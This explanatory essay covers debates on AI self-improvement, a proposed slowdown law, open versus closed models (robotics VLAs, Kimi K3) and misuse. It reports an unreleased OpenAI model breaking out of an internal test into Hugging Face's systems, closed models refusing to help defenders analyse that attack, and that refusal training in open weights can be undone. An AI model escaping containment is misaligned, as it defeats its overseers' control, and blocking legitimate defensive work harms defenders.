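Rocktäschel has worked on a way to check a model without examining its internals. In *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), an unnamed speaker from a neolab credits him with the idea of having one AI attack another from many angles. Developers then train the second AI to resist the attacks that worked. This would complement interpretability because it finds bad behaviour that an attacker can provoke. However, it may miss a model that behaves badly only in circumstances the attacker never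 thinks of.

### A pause or a slowdown?

Chen's programme presented all this as urgent because of Anthropic's June appeal. One version of the introduction described the appeal as a call for a pause, while the NetEase version described it as a call for a slowdown. "Pause" was a mistake, and "slowdown" fits Anthropic's position much better. Huxiu's August article on Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* also refers to a globally coordinated slowdown, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

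A pause would stop everyone now, while a slowdown mechanism would let them continue as they prepare to slow down together, with some way for each to confirm that the others are slowing down too. According to the August article, this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, since a company can hide a training run and has a great deal to gain by cheating.

In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal for a law that would put evaluators inside the laboratories and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would interrupt the loop that Recursive wants to run when people would need time to examine what the loop had produced.

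## What did the programme's guests say about open and closed models?

The waiting period in Amodei's proposal works only while a laboratory keeps its model's weights private, because nobody can recall published copies or see what people do with them. Chen's programme first covered open models in robotics, where several companies give away the software that controls their machines. It covered them again in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones.

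### Free brains for robots

PodDeck names Chen as host of the robotics special and lists three guests. Liyiming Ke works at Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, and Wang Hao works at the Chinese robotics company X Square Robot (自变量). Jan Liphardt, a Stanford professor, runs OpenMind, which makes an operating system for robots. The guests appear in interview excerpts, so Chen may not have asked every question herself.

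The special is about vision-language-action models, which take in a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce commands for a robot's motors. They learn largely from recordings of robots at work, which are scarce because a person often has to steer the robot by hand to make them. Developers of language models could start from existing text, but roboticists have no comparable store of data. This shortage helps explain why roboticists share so much.

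Chen divides the field into four camps. The academic camp includes the models OpenVLA and Octo. Universities gain citations, and a laboratory with a single robot arm can test an idea without training its own large model.

The camp of large companies includes Nvidia, with GR00T, and Google, with Gemini Robotics. Nvidia stands to gain when developers build on GR00T, since they are likely to need its chips. *对话NVIDIA和五源资本* (2024), an episode of the outlet's podcast, included a discussion of the products Nvidia already had for training robots, simulating them and running the finished models. Google is an odd fit for a programme about openness, because it launched Gemini Robotics in 2025 without publishing the weights.

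Another camp includes start-ups and Chinese organisations such as Xiaomi, Ant Group, Tsinghua University, Wang's company and OpenMind, but they have little in common commercially. A good free model advertises the young companies to engineers and customers who would otherwise never try their work.

Physical Intelligence belongs in a group of its own. Investors valued it at $5.6 billion, and Chen returned at the end to why it would give away its core model, π0 ("pi-zero"). In its announcement, reposted in *Physical Intelligence open-sources Pi0 robotics foundation model* (Hernández Dalas, 2025), the company said it hoped for new uses and for "public sharing of larger and more exciting datasets".

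Sacra's *Physical Intelligence open source flywheel* gives a more commercial explanation. Physical Intelligence wants π0 to become the standard software for many kinds of robots, and developers can adapt it with as little as 1 to 20 hours of recordings. Their experience with new machines and tasks helps the company improve the model.

Physical Intelligence can count on becoming well known by releasing π0, but much less on getting data from its users. Those who download the model don't have to send data back, and a company that has taught π0 a profitable job has good reason to keep its recordings private.

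According to PodDeck, the special also includes a Stanford professor, evidently Liphardt, answering as a father. He has made a safety argument in Stack Overflow's *Open source for awkward robots*. There he discusses a system that handles a robot's logic in ordinary language, and the idea of putting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly alter. Owners could then read the rules and confirm that the manufacturer hadn't changed them, but they still wouldn't know whether the robot followed them. For example, a robot could break a rule against harming people because it failed to notice a child behind a door.

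### The investor who pursued Kimi's founder

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Two days later TMTPost carried Silicon Valley 101's interview with Ye Qiyi (叶奇意), known as Kiwi, who had led an early investment in Moonshot for the food-delivery company Meituan. Chen's name (陈茜) appears before each question, so she conducted the interview. It is the clearest example of her questioning a venture investor.

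Ye told Chen that she and her colleagues used ChatGPT for about a week after its release and thought it might be the beginning of AGI. She doubted that China's older AI companies could commit to work with no foreseeable return, so she looked for people who believed in AGI. Yang Zhilin stood out because he had been trying to build bigger language models for years. He had worked on two, Transformer-XL and XLNet, as an intern at Google in 2019, and later worked on similar projects in Beijing and at Huawei.

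Ye took about four months to reach Yang. She visited his previous company three times and kept sending him friend requests on WeChat. She also persuaded engineers she knew to join Moonshot, and some of them vouched for her. When she met Yang in the spring of 2023, he summed up his goals for the year as "LTV", for long context (handling very long texts), truthfulness and video.

The engineers came from China's previous AI boom, which was led by four computer-vision companies: SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. About 80% of those Ye approached turned her down. They had already spent the most energetic years of their careers on AI, without much reward, and preferred to wait. The 10% to 20% who agreed were so excited that they didn't ask what they would get out of it.

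Ye makes belief in AGI sound like the deciding factor, but Moonshot's lower price also helped. She recalled that, before new investment, 01.AI and Baichuan were valued at nearly $1 billion and MiniMax and Zhipu at more than $1.5 billion, while Moonshot was cheaper. She was also speaking just after K3 had made the investment look like an excellent decision, and investors who lost money on equally fervent founders are rarely invited to explain how they chose them. Yang's research record is better evidence for her judgement because she could check it before she invested.

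Russ Salakhutdinov, Yang's doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon, told National Business Daily, in an interview that Wallstreetcn carried, that Yang could have had an academic career in America or a job at Apple but said he would regret not trying to start a company. Salakhutdinov's congratulations on K3 had set off an argument about why America failed to keep people like Yang, but a better job offer would probably not have been enough to keep him.

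Ye doesn't give openness as a reason for investing. According to The Wire China (2025), Kimi was originally closed, and Moonshot began releasing its models after another Chinese company, DeepSeek, became famous for cheap open ones in January 2025. Meituan had backed Yang about a year and a half before DeepSeek's success gave him this reason to release his models.

Chen Qian did not host Silicon Valley 101's other investor interviews. Hongjun (泓君), the outlet's founder and the podcast's lead host, presented the 2024 episode with Nvidia, in which the other guest was Chen Zhe of the venture firm 5Y Capital. Liu Yiming hosted the November 2025 episode, and the outlet warned in its title that large-scale commercial use of robots was still far off.

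### Who pays for a free model?

After K3 appeared, some Americans urged the White House to ban Chinese open models. According to a National Business Daily article reprinted by Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that open models are hard to make safe and leave companies with closed models less income to invest in computing power. The article also reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and 22 other American companies signed a letter supporting open weights.

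The worry about income is reasonable, because a task on K3 cost on average 34% of what it cost on Claude Fable 5, which gave customers a strong reason to switch. Wall Street analysts replied with the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Higher total spending would help Nvidia, which sells chips to both sides, but not a laboratory whose customers have left.

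A better reply is that customers have no duty to pay for a laboratory's next model. Nearly 200 companies and organisations told the White House that a ban would ruin many American start-ups and force users to pay the closed-model companies' high prices.

Makers of open models have their own trouble making money. *Has the AI race shifted*, a Fortune commentary by Shao and Graylin (2026), gives a mostly practical explanation for China's open models. American export controls limited the supply of advanced chips, so Chinese companies published their weights and let foreign cloud providers do much of the work of running them. Shao and Graylin answer the charge that open models make no money by pointing out that most users still pay someone to run them. But the users may be paying an American cloud company such as Fireworks, and a developer such as Moonshot gets nothing from the sale unless the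 licence requires a share.

Wang Tiezhen, who spent more than three years helping Chinese teams publish models through the sharing site Hugging Face, is much gloomier. In DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026), he asks whether this is the "darkest hour" for open models. There are now so many that a new one gets little attention, and companies with closed models have cut their costs enough to compete for the same customers. He advises developers to stop chasing benchmark scores and work out how to make money. He had already moved to Inferact, a company that makes models easier to run, so he has an interest in the answer.

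Wang also noted that an early open model ran on one gaming card, whereas a large one now needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when stored in four bits each. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, while the old gaming card had 8 gigabytes. Hardly anyone can run K3 at home, although anyone may download it, so most people who use open models rent them from a choice of suppliers.

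That choice still has value, as Hugging Face discovered in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an internal test and into the site's systems. According to the National Business Daily article, safety restrictions stopped the leading American closed models from helping to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. This is the best practical argument for openness in the debate, since Hugging Face needed a tool that no outside company could switch off. A company with closed models could answer this argument by giving verified defenders a less restricted model before an emergency.

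Nearly everyone in the dispute was defending a business. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the discussion shallow. Nvidia's letter and the closed companies' warnings both fit that description, though a self-interested warning can still be correct.

### Did anyone ask about misuse?

Chen's programmes dealt mainly with talent, technology and business. PodDeck's outline of the robotics special covers technical approaches, motives and alliances, but not what a malicious user could do with a downloaded model. Ye doesn't discuss misuse either when she tells Chen how she found and funded Yang. She praises the first Kimi chatbot for its "alignment", but as a reason it worked so well, alongside its handling of long texts. Liphardt came closest to the subject when he discussed his guardrails, but that was on another programme.

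Wang Tiezhen said that safety risks were making companies hesitate to publish their models. Shao and Graylin accept the worry for the sake of argument and conclude that America and China should cooperate on safety rules and evaluations, which could prevent a dangerous release but not undo one. They also suggest that the only reason for a ban may be to suppress competition, a view that is hard to reconcile with taking misuse seriously.

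A developer can also remove material about cyberattacks from the training data before release. This suits open models better than teaching them to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and someone with the weights can often undo the refusal training with a little extra training. If the knowledge was never there, an attacker has to supply it. But much of hacking consists of understanding programs and finding their mistakes, which also makes a model good at programming, so a model trained without attack manuals could still be good at hacking.

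### Opening the company instead

Silicon Valley 101's December 2023 episode on OpenAI's governance (E134), which has no named host, discussed more open ways of electing directors, rather than open models, and suggested Wikipedia as an example. It then described how Wikipedia, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla had each challenged Microsoft.

Wikipedia's volunteers help choose the trustees of the foundation that runs it. An AI laboratory could borrow that arrangement to give the public some control over its decisions while keeping its weights private, so that attackers wouldn't get a copy. Deciding who would vote is harder, because Wikipedia has a community of editors who do the work, whereas an AI company has customers, employees and investors, along with billions of other people who have to live with the results.

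### How far behind are open models?

In July, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had visited Moonshot, estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*, by Coutures, Drew and Holmes, reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard. Although Salakhutdinov supports open models, he was more cautious and thought people would have to use K3 in more applications before anyone could judge the real difference.

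In August Shao and Graylin thought that open models might be no more than a few months behind closed models. Their example was DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, placed one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its Intelligence Index, with a 60% lower cost per task. Such comparisons cover only publicly available models. OpenAI hadn't released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so the best closed models may be further ahead than the rankings show.

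A lag of a few months between closed and open models also limits how much a closed laboratory can prevent by being careful. If it refuses to let its model help with a cyberattack, an attacker may only need to wait for an open model to catch up. Defenders can use those months to find and fix the weaknesses first.
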